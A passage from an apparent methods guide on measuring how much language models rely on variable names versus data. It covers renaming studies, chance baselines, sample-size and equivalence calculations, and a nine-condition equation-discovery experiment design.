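Names can help on some questions and mislead on others, so hiding them may leave average accuracy unchanged even if they have large effects in both directions. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested neutral and misleading names separately on the same code. Models chose which of two descriptions matched a program, and the misleading names came from the program that the wrong description described. Neutral names changed the accuracy of three of the four models by less than half a point, but misleading names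 lowered it by 20 to 25 points. Testing only neutral names would have suggested that those three models hardly used names.

The same researchers also tested a task that didn't require the names. Models had to identify a variable's type, such as text or a whole number, when the surrounding code already determined the answer. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. So changing a label doesn't always reduce accuracy. But this test changed only one name at a time, and having to follow many new names could still reduce accuracy substantially.

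### Floors and ceilings

The small effect of neutral names in the two-description test may partly reflect how easy that test was. With the original names, those three models were right about 99% of the time, so they could lose some useful cues and still choose correctly. In a harder version, where the model saw one description and had to decide whether it matched, neutral names lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 88% to 80%.

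A score near zero also hides effects. Teuken-7B, the weakest model in the study by Deußer and colleagues, scored 0.00 on a set of school science questions both with and without names, which looks like perfect robustness. As a share of their original scores, Qwen2.5-72B and Teuken-7B had similar average losses without names, about 10% and 8%. The researchers compare the losses in points, 6.9 and 2.3, and conclude that more capable models rely more on names, but Qwen2.5-72B started with a much higher score.

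The chance baseline can also be wrong, so each condition needs its own. Asjad first estimated chance by comparing the real names in one function with the real names in another, which gave a similarity of 0.311. Claude's names scored 0.309, apparently no better than chance. But Claude's style of naming differs from a programmer's, so a fairer baseline compares Claude's names with the real names from a different function. That baseline was 0.237, so Claude's names were clearly better than chance.

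### How many tasks a 10-point drop requires

Testing the same tasks with and without names is much more efficient than testing two different sets, because the difficulty of each task cancels out. Let w be the share of tasks that the model solves only with the names, b the share it solves only without them, and d = w − b the drop in its score. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks should be about

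n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (w + b − d²) / d²

If w is 15% and b is 5%, the drop is 10 points and n = 7.84 × 0.19 / 0.01, or about 149 tasks.

| Solved only with names | Solved only without names | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 102 |
| 15% | 5% | 149 |
| 20% | 10% | 227 |

With two separate sets of tasks and scores of 60% and 50%, each set would need about 384 tasks.

Chance variation between runs raises both w and b. If a model solves a task half the time, two identical runs will have different outcomes half the time. Evaluators should therefore run each version several times, use the success rate for each task, and measure how much that rate varies when the prompt stays the same. The number of tasks needed is then 7.84 × s² / d², where s is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the change in success rate.

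Bisharat and colleagues ran each version five times, and the interval around Claude's 10.1-point drop implies that s was about 29 points. At that value, a repeat would need about 65 tasks to detect a 10-point drop. Under behaviour grading s was about 20 points, but detecting a 3-point drop would still take about 340 tasks. The benchmark has only 146 specifications of this kind. More runs per task can't fully make up for too few tasks, because names help on some tasks and hurt on others.

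Very small samples can make a positive result impossible. Asjad originally planned to use a rank test on five pairs, but the lowest p-value that test can give with so few pairs is 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. After an extension to 12 textbook functions, one type of renaming seemed to have an effect (p = 0.021), but the effect disappeared with all 25 functions.

### Showing that a difference is small

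If true and permuted feedback produce scores that don't differ significantly, the data may have had no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to show one. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. The evaluator decides in advance how large a difference would matter, for example 5 points, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

In ALIAS, the interval for GPT-5 under behaviour grading ran from −2.9 to 2.9 points, so the two versions were equivalent within 5 points. This isn't very reassuring, because GPT-5 solved only 10.9% of the tasks and 5 points is nearly half its score. Claude's interval ran from −0.2 to 6.7, so its drop was not significantly different from zero, but it wasn't shown to be within 5 points either. If the standard deviation were 20 points and there were no true difference, an evaluator would need about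 137 tasks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points.

Even equivalent scores don't show that a model ignored the data, so the evaluator should also compare the answers themselves.

### A complete design

The following design crosses three kinds of names with three kinds of data in an equation-discovery task. For example, the model might be given 20 measurements of kinetic energy, which is proportional to mass times speed squared, and have to find the form of that law.

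| | Versions |
|---|---|
| Names | real (mass, speed); neutral (x1, x2); misleading (mass and speed exchanged) |
| Data | true; permuted (the 20 energies reassigned at random); absent |

The misleading names imply that energy depends on the square of the column that actually contains the mass, so the evaluator can tell from an answer whether the model followed the names or the data. The evaluator multiplies each column by an undisclosed factor so that the model can't recognize the law from familiar constants. The evaluator also provides the measurements, because a model that chose its own experiments would collect different data in each condition.

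The prompt has the same wording in all nine conditions. It includes a warning that the names may be wrong and the measurements may be missing or unrelated, followed by two questions: what is the most likely law, and do the data support it? With real names and no data, the textbook law is a sensible guess, but the right answer to the second question is no.

The design needs three checks before the main experiment:

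- A numerical fitting program should find the law from the true data in every task and fail on the permuted data.
- A model whose prompt includes a handbook of the laws should give the textbook law when it sees real names and no data. This is the positive control for recall. Fine-tuning an open model on half the tasks, as in ALIAS, would test memory more directly.
- With neutral names and true data, the tested model should be able to find very simple laws, such as a sum. Otherwise it may be failing because of the format.

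Three comparisons matter most: true data against absent data, with real names; true data against permuted data, with neutral names; and neutral names against misleading names, with true data. Allowing for three tests raises the number of tasks needed from 149, in the earlier example, to about 200. The tasks should come from different formulas, since results from 200 versions of one law would be weak evidence about other laws. Running each task five times in each of the nine conditions takes 9,000 runs.

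| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Real names give the right law with true, permuted and absent data | The names are enough, so success with true data is no evidence of learning |
| Real names work only with true data, and neutral names fail | The model needs both names and data, and anonymisation removed useful information |
| Neutral names work only with true data | The data determined the answer, though the model may have chosen among laws it already knew |
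| Neutral names beat the chance baseline without data | The prompt reveals the law, or the model favours common forms that happen to be right |
| Neutral names beat chance with permuted data but not without data | The values reveal what the system is |
| With true data, neutral names give the right law and misleading names give the one they imply | The model can find the law, but the names outweigh the data |
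| With true data, neutral and misleading names both give laws that fit neither the names nor the data | The analysis is too hard, and the result says nothing about recall |
| Misleading names without data don't give the law they imply | The names are too weak to mislead, so success with true data doesn't show that the data overcame them |
| With neutral names, true and permuted data give equivalent scores | The data did not improve accuracy, but the proposed formulas may still have changed |

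A model can show several of these patterns at once. One like Agent A in the opening example could state the right law when given only the real names, and could also find it from true data with neutral names.

If the names affect the model's answers more than the data do, the evaluator should repeat that condition with 5, 20 and 100 measurements to distinguish a strong prior from a failure to use the data.
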